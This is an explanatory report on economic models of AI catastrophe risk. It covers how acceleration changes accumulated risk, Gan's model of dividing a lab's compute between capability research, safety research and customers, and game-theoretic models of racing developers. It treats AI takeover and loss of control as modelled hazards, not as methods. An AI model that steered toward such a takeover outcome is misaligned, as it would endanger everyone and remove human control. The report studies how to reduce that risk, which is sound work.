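Suppose the yearly chance of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology, and the world needs 40 years to get through a stage where that chance is 0.5 percent. The chance of catastrophe over the whole stage is 18 percent. If all technology develops twice as fast, the stage lasts 20 years and the chance drops to 9.5 percent. A world that stayed at that stage forever would almost certainly suffer a catastrophe eventually.

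In the simple case, the argument holds however high the danger peaks, because halving the time spent at every level halves the accumulated danger. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspected that it fails if the danger ahead is high enough, and this objection has force if the world is fairly safe now and could use a delay to lower the peak. The benefit of growing richer also takes time. Readers of the 2020 version, commenting on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, noted that its graphs cover hundreds of years, while people usually discuss AI risk over 20 to 100. If superintelligence is only a few years away, societies won't become much richer before they have to deal with it.

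The 2024 version of the paper also concerns acceleration that affects all sectors equally. A race to build more capable AI speeds up one technology, and safety research may not keep pace. The argument therefore supports faster progress in general, including in safety research, much more clearly than it supports faster progress in AI capabilities alone.

A model with only state risk can lead to a bad choice of launch date if most of the danger is in the launch. In the table for Binder's rule, launching after 10 years instead of 20 avoids about one percentage point of background risk but raises the launch risk from 2.7 to 7.4 percent. A planner who counted only the background risk would choose the earlier date and lower humanity's chance of survival by almost four percentage points.

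A one-off deadline model makes the opposite mistake if danger continues after the launch. The following extension of Binder's rule is original. Suppose a successful launch reduces the background risk to δ₁ a year instead of zero, and the planner maximises humanity's expected survival time. Bostrom's formula then applies with extinction risks in place of death rates:

P* = (δ − δ₁) / (k + δ)

If superintelligence removes only half of the background risk, the threshold halves to 0.5 percent and the best wait grows from 30 to 37 years. If it leaves the world more dangerous than before, the planner should never launch. Continuing danger also means that safety research done after superintelligence arrives still has value, so a safety funder should have money left at that point. Gan's model of a laboratory's computing power includes both kinds of risk.

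## Dividing a laboratory's computing power: Gan's model

Bostrom's planner picks a launch date directly, but a company can only influence the date through how much computing power (compute) it puts into building stronger systems. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models that decision as a control problem. A laboratory divides its compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers. This division determines the arrival date, which is therefore endogenous (dependent on the planner's own choices).

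The planner is a regulator who can set how the laboratory divides its compute. The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the laboratory puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers, and the takeoff lasts 18 months.

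### The equations

Capability F runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. The shares of compute for capability research, safety research and customers are x, s and i, which add up to 1. The stock of compute, K = e^(Gt), doubles every six months whatever the regulator does. The rest of the system is

dF/dt = φ(F)·(x·K)^ε

dR/dt = σ·y(s)

λ = [a(F) + b(F)·dF/dt]·e^(−R)

In the first equation, ε is a returns exponent like η. Gan sets it to one half, so halving the research share slows progress to 71 percent of its former pace. The factor φ(F) rises tenfold over the takeoff period because better models speed up the research that produces their successors.

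R is the stock of safety knowledge. (Gan writes it as S, the letter used here for the survival probability.) It grows at a rate that depends on the productivity of safety research, σ, and on the safety share:

y(s) = 1/2 + 1/2·√(s/0.05)

When a company devotes 5 percent of its compute to safety, half of its learning comes from models it has already deployed. The other half comes from the safety compute, which has diminishing returns, so doubling the share to 10 percent speeds up overall learning by only about a fifth.

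The third equation gives the catastrophe hazard λ, the chance per month that people irreversibly lose control of AI, given that they haven't already. The term a(F) is the state risk of using a model with capability F, and b(F) is the transition risk of each step to a stronger one. Safety knowledge reduces both in the same proportion. At the full-speed safety share, a month of research reduces all later hazard by about 8 percent.

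Adding up λ over the takeoff period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). The regulator chooses the shares over time to minimize H, subject to two limits. The first is on the value of the services that customers lose. Services at each moment are worth √(10^F·i·K), discounted at 3 percent a year, so customers benefit from both better models and more compute. In Gan's main results, customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value they would have received during a full-speed takeoff, or about two months' worth. The second limit, which represents the lead over a rival, is that no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

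Gan took the main risk figures from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from August 2026. In its example, takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of AI takeover, which regulation based on safety assessments could reduce to about 40 percent. The example also assumes that Chinese industry would need about a year to catch up. The group offered these numbers "for the sake of example". To turn the 40 percent into a value for σ, Gan treated the regulation as a 12-month pause at the start, with no growth in compute. The results therefore depend on the AI Futures Project's judgments and Gan's interpretation of them, and are not estimates of the real danger.

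### What it costs to slow down

If the laboratory halves its research share, progress at any given capability and amount of compute is slower by a factor of √2. Without compute growth, the 18-month takeoff would last 18 × √2, or 25.5 months, a delay of 7.5 months. But the laboratory's compute keeps growing, so by progressing more slowly it reaches the later stages with more compute than it would have had at full speed.

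To find the actual delay, we can add up the research capacity that the laboratory uses. With compute doubling every six months and ε at one half, capacity doubles every twelve. By month t, the full-speed laboratory has accumulated an amount proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1, which is 1.83 at month 18. The slowed laboratory needs √2 times as much, so it finishes when

2^(t/12) = 1 + 1.83·√2

which is at month 22.1. Halving research therefore delays completion by 4.1 months. Recursive improvement doesn't change this calculation, because φ depends on how capable the models are and not on when the laboratory builds them.

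The same method can test the AI Futures Project's example split of compute, which gives 70 percent to customers, 25 percent to safety and 5 percent to capability research. In an original calculation with Gan's equations, cutting research's share from 50 to 5 percent delays the end of the takeoff by 15 months, which exceeds the 12-month limit. This 90 percent cut less than doubles the length of the takeoff because research responds so weakly to compute.

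### Taking compute from customers or from research

An extra unit of safety compute has to come from one of the other two uses. If it comes from customers, every level of capability arrives on the same date as before, with more safety knowledge in place. The only other change is that customers get less service until the end of the takeoff.

If the unit comes from capability research, customers keep their share but each new level arrives later. Safety research then has more time before each level, which lowers the hazard, but the laboratory also spends longer at each level, which adds state risk. Gan compares these effects at the best constant shares the regulator can reach by taking from customers alone: 50 percent for capability research, 14.8 percent for safety and 35.2 percent for customers. At those shares, the benefit of the extra learning time is more than five times the harm from longer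 exposure, so a unit taken from research cuts 25 percent more hazard than a unit taken from customers.

That advantage depends on safety research being productive enough. If σ were below 16 percent of its assumed value, the longer exposure would outweigh the extra learning, and taking compute from customers would reduce the hazard more.

Slowing research also makes customers wait longer for each improvement in quality and for the end of the takeoff, when the laboratory no longer needs compute for capability research. How much the second delay matters depends on what happens to the freed compute. In one of Gan's two cases, all of it can immediately serve customers, and their share jumps to 95 percent. In the other, none of it can, perhaps because the company built its data centres for training, and their share stays at 45 percent.

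The table shows the effect of moving one percentage point of compute into safety. The figures are Gan's, rescaled so that services are a percentage of those in a full-speed takeoff.

| | From customers | From research, if freed compute can serve customers | From research, if it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay in finishing | None | 0.11 months | 0.11 months |
| Fall in cumulative hazard | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
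| Services lost | 1.26% | 2.11% | 1.18% |
| Fall in hazard per 1% of services lost | 0.026 | 0.019 | 0.035 |

In the first case, the regulator should take the compute from customers, because slowing research would postpone a large jump in service. In the second, it should take the compute from research. The two sources are equally good when customers would receive 63.5 percent of compute after the takeoff, which means that finishing the research would raise the value of services by 34 percent. Research is the better source when the increase would be smaller than that. The increase is 64 percent in the first case and 13 percent in the second.

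The threshold depends on the size of the sacrifice. As customers lose compute, each further unit is worth more to them, while the loss from slowing research doesn't rise in the same way. If customers may lose more than 30 percent of takeoff services instead of 11.5 percent, taking compute from research becomes the smaller loss in both cases.

Gan assumes that capability research stops being useful when the takeoff ends. If a company went on to build stronger systems, it wouldn't free the compute, and the second case would be more realistic. But a delay would then also postpone those later improvements, which have no value in the model.

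The model has to treat this final stage consistently. In a variant that Gan rejects, customers always go back to 45 percent of compute after the takeoff, even though they could use more. The regulator can then serve them better by cutting research to 2 percent once capability is halfway up its range and giving customers 93 percent for the rest of the takeoff. The best two-stage rule in this variant extends the takeoff to month 27.6 and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 38.6 percent. In Gan's two main cases, the best two-stage rules lower it only to 51 or 52 percent, so 12 to 14 points of the improvement come from the odd assumption that finishing the takeoff makes customers worse off.

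### Why safety should come early

The regulator also has to decide when to use the extra safety compute. Gan's answer follows from the shadow value of safety knowledge. A small addition to R at date t reduces every later hazard by the same proportion, so it is worth more when there is more hazard left to reduce. Its shadow value is the hazard still ahead,

A(t) = ∫ λ(v) dv, with v running from t to the end of the takeoff

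which can only fall as time passes.

On the best schedule, the last bit of compute must be worth the same in safety research as in serving customers:

A·σ / (4·√(0.05·s)) = ν·e^(−rt)·√(10^F·K) / (2·√i)

The left side is the shadow value of knowledge times the extra knowledge that a slightly larger safety share produces. The right side is the extra service that customers would get from the same compute, multiplied by ν, the hazard reduction that giving up one more unit of services could achieve. Because the cap applies to the total loss of services over the whole period, ν is the same at every date.

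Squaring both sides gives the ratio of safety compute to customer compute, s/i. Taking logarithms and differentiating then gives its growth rate:

2·(growth rate of σ) − 2·λ/A − G + 2r − ln(10)·dF/dt

If the productivity of safety research is constant, the first term is zero. The second is negative because the remaining hazard is shrinking. The third and fifth are negative because a given share of compute provides more service as compute grows and models improve. Only the discounting term is positive, and at 3 percent a year it is negligible. Even without the second and fifth terms, the ratio falls by more than 10 percent a month, so the regulator should front-load safety relative to customer use.

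The ratio rises only if the productivity of safety research grows fast enough to outweigh everything else. If σ rises exponentially with capability, it must increase more than 3.16-fold over the takeoff period. This threshold is the square root of ten because Gan assumes that model quality rises tenfold. If quality rose only fourfold, the threshold would be twofold.

Passing this limit is necessary but not sufficient, because σ also has to outpace compute growth and the shrinking hazard. In an original calculation using Gan's full-speed path and hazard profile, productivity would have to rise about 16-fold before the ratio increased at any date. A smaller rise could be enough if knowledge goes out of date. Gan finds that the ratio could increase if productivity triples and stronger models make half of the earliest knowledge useless.

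The result depends on three modelling choices. The first is that a unit of services counts the same at every date. In economic growth models, people care less about additional consumption as they get richer, so they shift resources towards safety over time, the opposite of Gan's result. The second is that the danger ends with the takeoff, which is why A shrinks to zero. The third is that learning depends on the share of compute used for safety, not the amount. If the speed of the part of safety research that uses compute rose with the square root of the stock of compute, growth in compute would raise the value of both uses equally and drop out of the formula.

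The third choice seems the hardest to defend. Capability research in the same model speeds up as compute grows, and large safety experiments presumably would too. Even if they did, the shrinking hazard and the rising quality of service would be reasons to do safety work early.

### How much the schedules achieve

The table shows the catastrophe probabilities that Gan calculated for rules that take compute only from customers. Customers lose 11.5 percent of takeoff services under every restricted schedule, and none of these schedules delays any level of capability.

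| Schedule | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Full speed, with 5% for safety throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% for safety throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% for safety for the first 12 months, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages, starting at more than a third and falling to 5% | 51.0% |

Better timing alone lowers the probability by nearly seven percentage points without leaving customers worse off. The two-stage schedule provides most of that reduction, and a regulator could check its one change of shares much more easily than the eleven in the twelve-stage schedule. In the twelve-stage schedule, safety compute falls to its 5 percent minimum halfway through the rise in capability, which is month 15 of 18 because progress is slow at first and very fast at the end. Three quarters of the full-speed danger comes after that month, but by then there is little time for new knowledge to help.

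Gan also starts from a lower full-speed probability of 25 percent, one forecasting group's estimate of the chance of misaligned AI takeover by 2100. The best twelve-stage schedule reduces it to 14 percent, and reduces a starting probability of 10 percent to 5.3 percent. In every case the schedule cuts cumulative hazard by almost half, because Gan scales the hazard without changing its shape or the productivity of safety research.

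That reduction is only as reliable as the value of σ. If the 12-month pause would have lowered the risk from 75 percent to 50 percent instead of 40, the same kind of schedule lowers it only to 58 percent. If the pause would have lowered the risk to 30 percent, the schedule lowers it to 43 percent.

The assumption that danger ends with the takeoff matters even more. In one of Gan's variants, the state risk of the final models continues after the takeoff and falls only as safety knowledge grows. The probability of catastrophe is 99.98 percent at full speed and 99.25 percent under a constant rule that gives safety 14.5 percent of compute. The choice between taking compute from customers and taking it from research barely changes, but neither source makes the world safe.

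### When slowing research adds more

At the 11.5 percent limit, letting the regulator slow research as well improves the twelve-stage result by less than one percentage point. If freed compute can't serve customers, the probability falls from 51.0 to 50.1 percent, with a delay of half a month. If it can, the best rule found barely slows research.

Slowing research reduces the risk much more when customers can give up more service. If the lab is allowed to cut takeoff services by 69 percent, the best schedule that doesn't slow research lowers the risk to 30 percent. Slowing research as well lowers it to 21 percent, with a delay of about three months, if the freed compute can serve customers, and to 14.5 percent, with a delay of about five months, if it can't.

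The largest cuts to research come at the start of the takeoff. An early cut delays all the later dangers, which gives safety research more time, and the extra months pass while the models are still fairly weak. The AI Futures Project recommends the opposite, arguing that slowing down is most valuable late, when haste is riskier and smarter AI systems can help with alignment.

This disagreement is partly about productivity, since Gan's baseline assumes researchers get no benefit from smarter assistants. In Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the best time to start a year-long pause moves from the first month to the ninth if productivity triples and half of early knowledge fades.

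The case for slowing late is also much stronger if companies would really switch off their best models while they wait. On Gan's full-speed path, the state risk just before the end is about 0.6 a month, so standing still for a month would mean a 45 percent chance of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project imagines that a company with strong evidence of misalignment would take the model out of use until it had a fix. That would remove much of the state risk, but the regulator in Gan's model can't do it.

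### Which source the evidence favours

The choice between customers and research is sensitive to several inputs. The threshold in the table is again the share of compute customers would need to receive after the takeoff for the two sources to be equally good. A high threshold favours slowing research.

| Assumption changed | Threshold | Cheaper source if freed compute can serve customers | Cheaper source if it cannot |
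|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | Customers | Research |
| Takeoff lasts 9 months | 60.6% | Customers | Research |
| Takeoff lasts 36 months | 60.9% | Customers | Research |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% | Research | Research |
| Capability research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% | Customers | Customers |
| ε is 0.3 | 98.2% | Research | Research |
| ε is 1 | 41.1% | Customers | Customers |
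| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no compute | 116% | Research | Research |
| Value of services diminishes faster (power 1/4) | 240% | Research | Research |
| Value of services diminishes more slowly (power 3/4) | 42.9% | Customers | Customers |

A laboratory that already devotes most of its compute to research loses little time when it gives up a percentage point of that share. A low ε has the same effect, because research then hardly slows when it loses compute. If safety learning mostly happens without dedicated compute, extra time helps safety more than extra compute does.

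Gan tried to estimate how much of its compute a real company uses for research. According to Anthropic's filing to go public, paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of its spending on compute in 2025 and 27 percent in the first half of 2026. At least 73 percent in that half-year therefore went to research, model development, internal use and free users. Gan's results favor slowing research when its share exceeds 64 percent, so by these figures research should give up the compute, even if customers could use everything it frees. But the 73 percent includes free users, who are also customers, and Anthropic doesn't say how much compute they use, so research's true share could be below 64 percent. Estimates of research's share at OpenAI are above the threshold for 2024, at about three quarters, and below it for 2025, at about half.

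Evidence on demand supports the same conclusion. Studies of what people pay for AI output find that a 1 percent price rise reduces use by only slightly more than 1 percent in the short run. If prices reflect the value of the last unit bought, the value of extra service falls much faster than Gan's square root implies, which strongly favours slowing research. Customers may respond more once they have time to adjust.

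The exponent ε is also uncertain. If it is below 0.31, the compute should come from research in both cases. The average estimate for research in general is about 0.2, but it measures the response to money and labour, and nobody has a good estimate for compute. On balance, the baseline advice to take compute from customers looks weaker than the alternative of taking it from research, although Gan's finding that safety compute should come early doesn't depend on that advice.

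Two other changes matter less. If freed compute reaches customers gradually over 6 to 24 months, finishing early brings the whole expansion forward, so delay loses more and the case for taking compute from customers is stronger. Changing the assumptions about how the hazard splits between state and transition risk, or how late it comes, leaves the threshold between about 62 and 65 percent.

### Safety work that speeds up capabilities

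Some safety research also makes models more capable. For example, a method that gets a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and more useful. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and assumes that giving 25 percent of compute to safety would advance capabilities as much as giving another 5 percent to capability research. Gan uses the same ratio, so each unit of safety compute also counts as a fifth of a unit of capability compute.

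With this spillover, the example shares that left 5 percent for capability research now meet the deadline. Safety work doubles the effective research effort, which cuts the delay from 15 months to about 10.

In Gan's own policies the direct effect is small. Under a constant rule that gives 50 percent of compute to capability research and 14.5 percent to safety, by Gan's equations, the spillover brings the end forward by about six days and raises the probability of catastrophe from 58.1 to 58.7 percent. Even if safety compute advanced capabilities exactly as much as capability research does, the faster pace would cancel less than a quarter of the benefit of the added safety compute. (This last calculation is this report's, not Gan's.) This is again because Gan assumes a high value of σ. If safety research were much weaker, its benefit might not be worth the faster progress.

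The indirect effect is larger and works in the opposite direction. Faster progress gives customers better models sooner, which leaves room under the cap for more safety compute. The regulator can also take some of that compute from capability research without changing any date. At a spillover of one fifth, ten extra points for safety could come from eight points of customer compute and two of research. A regulator who knew about the spillover could therefore reach about 53 percent, lower than with no spillover.

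That result holds only because lost services are the constraint on the regulator. It would do little to reassure someone who thinks the main danger is arriving too soon, or who doubts that the regulator would use the extra room for safety.

Knowing about the spillover in advance is valuable for the same reason. Gan considers a regulator who must fix constant shares before learning how safety research works, and tests 13 possibilities that differ in how productive the research is, whether its results carry over to stronger models and whether danger continues after the takeoff. In the ten cases without spillover, the best fixed rule comes within 0.28 percentage points of the best comparable rule for a regulator who knew the truth. With spillover, the gap can reach 5.9 points at the 11.5 percent limit. The comparison covers a limited set of constant rules, and the 0.28-point figure measures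 only how much the regulator loses by not knowing the truth. In several of these cases, the catastrophe probability stays above 90 percent whatever the regulator does.

In practice, a company could also label capability research as safety research. Anthropic used rough labels to estimate that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the results of research done with their safety compute, so that any capability gains would also help their competitors. This would weaken the incentive to mislabel research, but the most relevant experiments might not be run on the newest models.

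### A known date that moves and an unknown date that doesn't

Cook and Corlouer make nearly the opposite simplification, assuming a funder who doesn't know when AGI will arrive and can't affect the date. Gan's regulator can affect it and knows exactly how long the takeoff will last under any set of shares. Cook and Corlouer suggested replacing p(t) with p(t, I), so that a funder with more influence I over developers could delay AGI, but they didn't solve that version. They also left out the possibility that large spending on safety draws attention to AI and speeds up investment in capabilities.

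Both models can recommend early effort, but for different reasons. Cook and Corlouer's funder spends early because AGI may arrive before later spending can help. In Gan's model, the end date is known, and early safety research is valuable because it protects the laboratory through every later stage. The danger in Gan's model is also spread over the whole takeoff instead of coming once, when AGI arrives.

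Gan's results suggest that treating the date as fixed makes little difference when the planner can make only a small sacrifice. At the 11.5 percent limit, the best schedules move the date by at most half a month, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by less than a point. The assumption makes a large difference when customers can give up much more, or when research already uses most of the compute. If research starts with 65 percent of the compute and freed compute can't serve customers, slowing research lowers the probability by a further 8.5 points.

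A funder outside the laboratory has less power than this regulator, who can set every share of computing power and make the company comply. The regulator also controls only one company. The model represents the company's rivals as a fixed 12-month limit, so they don't speed up or slow down in response to what the company does.

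## When competing developers set the date

Each AI developer picks its own speed while watching the others, so the arrival date depends on all of their choices, and no funder or regulator sets it. Economists study such situations by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out an early model of this kind. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds AI first, and its s is the probability that the AI is safe. The losers' caution makes no difference. If no team knows anyone's capability, the chance of disaster is

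1 − μ/(e·n)

or zero if that is negative. Here n is the number of teams and μ is how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. The enmity e runs from 0, for teams that don't care who wins, to 1, for teams that consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. With μ and e both at 1, the chance is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. If two teams can see each other's capabilities, it rises to 67 percent, because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions.

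The model has no dates, so it determines how careless the winner is but not when it finishes.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development so that safety research could catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

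Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment, and a firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, which is below 1. While the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Above it, both firms face a catastrophe hazard that can grow with the distance, and a catastrophe ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, firm 1 earns

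e^(α·A₁ − β·A₂)

where A₁ and A₂ are the two capabilities and α is larger than β. A firm's own progress raises its profit, and its rival's progress lowers it by less.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns. In the racing pattern, both firms always advance at full speed. In the pacing pattern, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader runs to a chosen distance above the threshold, which may be zero, and then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level, they wait for the threshold and then advance with it at speed g.

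The catastrophe hazard determines which pattern is an equilibrium. When both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is lower than that, racing pays even though it is dangerous, and permanent pacing is impossible. A firm whose rival races regardless faces a different comparison. Its rival's progress will hurt it anyway, so slowing down gives up (1 − g)·α of growth. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds that higher figure. Between the two cutoffs, both patterns are equilibria. (When the hazard varies with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same.)

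One of their examples, rescaled here to yearly rates, has α at 20 percent, β at 10 percent and a discount rate of 30 percent. The table applies their cutoffs to three speeds of safety progress, assuming a constant hazard of 9 percent a year above the threshold.

| Speed of safety progress, relative to racing | Pacing is possible from a hazard of | Racing is possible up to a hazard of | Equilibria at 9% |
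|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 19% | Racing only |
| 50% | 5% | 10% | Both |
| 60% | 4% | 8% | Pacing only |

In the middle row, each firm's payoff is worth 4.0 years of current profit if both pace from the threshold, but only 3.45 years if both race. Neither firm can get the higher payoff alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with the same cutoffs, a leader that slows down until a racing rival catches up gets 3.40, slightly less than it gets by racing.

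Even firms that follow the pacing pattern won't pause if safety is too far behind. Our own calculation from the paper's formulas shows that, at a constant hazard of 9 percent, firms that are level with each other will wait for the threshold only if it can be reached within about 15 months, and will otherwise race forever.

Faster safety progress favours pacing, because racing then gains firms less extra growth. But it doesn't always rule racing out. If the hazard is proportional to the distance above the threshold, faster safety progress also keeps racing firms closer to the threshold, which makes racing less dangerous. If the hazard rises slowly enough with that distance, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

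Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. In an extension of the model, a firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed delay, when the rival deploys its new AI model. A firm that cheats by racing can build a lead of (1 − g) times the delay before its rival reacts. In the middle row's example, again by an original calculation, pacing survives a delay of up to about six years at a 9 percent hazard but only about ten months at 6 percent. Above 10 percent it survives any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators within the companies, such as METR, could shorten the delay. The extension assumes that an AI model is dangerous only after deployment, so it leaves out the risks of using powerful systems internally.

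### When stopping is final

In an earlier model by the same economists, each firm decides only when to stop for good. Fudenberg and Koh assume in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) that the danger comes from developing the technology and ends when both firms stop. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, neither goes beyond the point where the hazard equals the profit growth it could get by advancing alone. A firm that stops there knows its rival will stop too.

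If a firm learns late that its rival has stopped, racing until disaster can become an equilibrium. In one example, with a hazard of 100 percent a year, a discount rate of 10 percent, and α and β of 50 and 25 percent, this requires an average delay of more than 15 years. Distrust is a greater problem. Suppose each firm thinks its rival has only about an 8 percent chance of being rational and will otherwise never stop. Every equilibrium then ends in disaster if the average delay is between roughly 7 and 28 months. A shorter delay makes it worthwhile to stop first, while a longer one makes it possible to stop together, because waiting to check on the rival takes too long to be tempting.

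The results change if the danger continues after the firms stop, as a state risk does. Stopping then avoids only the further increase in danger. A firm stops when

α ≤ λ′ / (r + λ)

where λ is the catastrophe hazard, λ′ is how much another year of development would add to it and r is the discount rate. Suppose α is 20 percent and r is 10 percent. A firm facing a hazard of 10 percent that rises by four percentage points a year is just willing to stop. If the hazard is 30 percent and rises equally fast, the right side falls to 10 percent and the firm continues, because it has less future profit left to protect.

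This gives safety research an awkward role. By the same formula, research that removes a constant amount of danger makes firms stop sooner. Research that halves the danger at every level of technology makes them go further. In the first case above, the hazard would be 5 percent and would rise by two points a year, so the right side would be 13 percent and the firm would continue. (These numerical cases are original.)

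### Racing at an expected loss

More danger makes restraint easier in most of Fudenberg and Koh's results. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. The first player to deploy AGI pays a cost I and, with probability π, wins a prize V, of which the loser gets a share S. With probability 1 − π, the AGI is misaligned and each player loses D. The payoffs are

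Leader: (1 − S)·π·V − (1 − π)·D − I

Follower: S·π·V − (1 − π)·D

Leading and following carry the same expected loss from catastrophe, so it cancels when a player compares them. A player therefore prefers to lead once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)·π), however large the catastrophe's damage D is. But deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)·D)/((1 − S)·π). Tan calls the gap between these thresholds the "suicide region".

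In a made-up case, I is $100 billion, D is $1 trillion, π is 80 percent and the loser gets nothing. A player deploys for any prize above $125 billion, although deployment has a positive expected value only above $375 billion. With a prize of $200 billion, the leader expects to lose $140 billion and the follower $200 billion, so each would rather lead. Raising D to $10 trillion would raise the $375 billion threshold to about $2.6 trillion and leave the $125 billion threshold unchanged.

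A player who thinks its own system is safer has a further reason to hurry. If it believes its rival has only a 70 percent chance of success, leading avoids another $100 billion of expected damage. That equals the whole cost of deployment, so the player would deploy for any prize, however small.

The cancellation depends on the assumption that if a player waits, its rival will deploy anyway at the same level of risk. This leaves out the possibility that neither deploys, which would be worth zero to both and better than either payoff in the example. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm's restraint can lead its rival to hold back too, so the danger does affect the firm's choice. Tan's result fits the last moments of a race between players who can't make or verify an agreement, but it doesn't show that danger never deters anyone.

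Tan proposes sharing the prize. In the example, giving the loser 40 percent would raise the lower threshold to $625 billion, the level at which deployment benefits the two players jointly. A fine on the leader could have the same effect, but it would have to be twice D, and Tan concedes that no company or government could post that much as collateral.

### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

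Gan estimates the incentives to race using the takeoff model from the single-laboratory compute problem. Each of three laboratories chooses a share of compute for capability research and keeps it throughout, with safety fixed at 5 percent. A catastrophe destroys everything they hope to gain. Finishing earlier also improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, with a one-year lead multiplying its odds against a rival by 2.5.

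| | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four laboratories racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, if speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

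The common rule sets the same research share for everyone to maximise the laboratories' joint payoff. Under it, another month's delay is worthwhile if it reduces cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, the monthly discount rate. A racing laboratory requires

N·r + κ·(N − 1)·w

where N is the number of laboratories, r is the discount rate, κ is how strongly a lead affects the odds and w is the prize's share of everything at stake. With Gan's numbers, this is 8.3 points. Discounting accounts for 0.25 of them. Another 0.5 arises because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and the remaining 7.5 come from competition for the prize.

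Gan chose κ so that the laboratories would race at 50 percent, with the prize supplying whatever incentive the other two motives didn't, so the 7.5 isn't an independent measurement. The prize's share of the extra danger also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest for the prize closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule if it is removed first, but 39 percent if it is removed second. If racing carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75, the figures are 69 and 20 percent. Racing at this speed requires both motives, and the model can't be used to determine precisely how much each contributes.

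Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on September 29, 2026. The companies promised safety controls and audits but accepted no limit on speed. In the model, each laboratory therefore gains as much from speeding up as it did before the accord.

### What this means for a safety funder

Neither Gan nor Fudenberg and Koh model a funder with a spending schedule, so applying their results to one is inference. Most directly, the results imply that the hazard rate of arrival depends on how many developers there are and how they treat each other. In Gan's table, a fourth competitor shortens the takeoff by more than three months. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, identical firms facing identical dangers may either race or pace. A funder who can't tell which they will do should give weight to both an early and a late date. The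 hazard rate then falls as time passes without AI, as in the earlier example of the fast and slow worlds. Unlike saving, paying for monitoring that makes pacing possible could change the date itself.

Developers may also respond to safety progress by speeding up, as they do in Gan's model. If every laboratory must give safety 25 percent of its compute instead of 5, the racing laboratories raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent. The catastrophe probability falls to 54 percent. By an original calculation with Gan's equations, it would have fallen to 46 percent if the research share had stayed at 50, so the faster race cancels about a quarter of the benefit. More productive safety research also leads laboratories to race faster, which cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain. But less productive safety research doesn't slow the race, since at three quarters of the assumed productivity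 the laboratories' research share is 95 percent.

Tan's formula also implies that better safety speeds up deployment. Raising π from 80 to 90 percent lowers the prize that triggers deployment from $125 billion to $111 billion, although it narrows the region of expected loss much more. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, firms speed up to match faster safety progress but stay at the threshold, so AI arrives sooner without becoming more dangerous.

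An original extension of the fixed-fund model shows how research loses value if it brings AI's arrival forward. Suppose the hazard rate of arrival is 10 percent a year and the field produces one unit of research a year, so it expects to produce ten more units before AI arrives. If one extra unit permanently raises the hazard rate to 10.1 percent, expected future research falls by about 0.1 units, and the extra unit has a net value of about 0.9. If it raises the hazard rate to 11 percent, it loses nearly all its value. The loss is greatest when most of the research is still to come. A funder should therefore start with research that developers can't use to build AI faster, and be most careful about the rest early on.

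Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, extends Tan's model and reaches a related result. A broker arranges cooperation between laboratories, charges them a fee and spends it on alignment research. The region of expected loss closes in finite time if the research adds little to capabilities, but expanding the scheme doesn't help if it adds too much.

Many single-planner models represent rivals as a fixed deadline. In Gan's racing model, this approximation is good when restraint is moderate. When one laboratory cuts its research share to 10 percent, its rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 46 percent, which by Gan's equations delays them by about half a month. When it cuts its share almost to zero, they reduce theirs to 35 percent and finish two months later. Even this extreme restraint achieves only 27 percent of the risk reduction that a common rule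 would.

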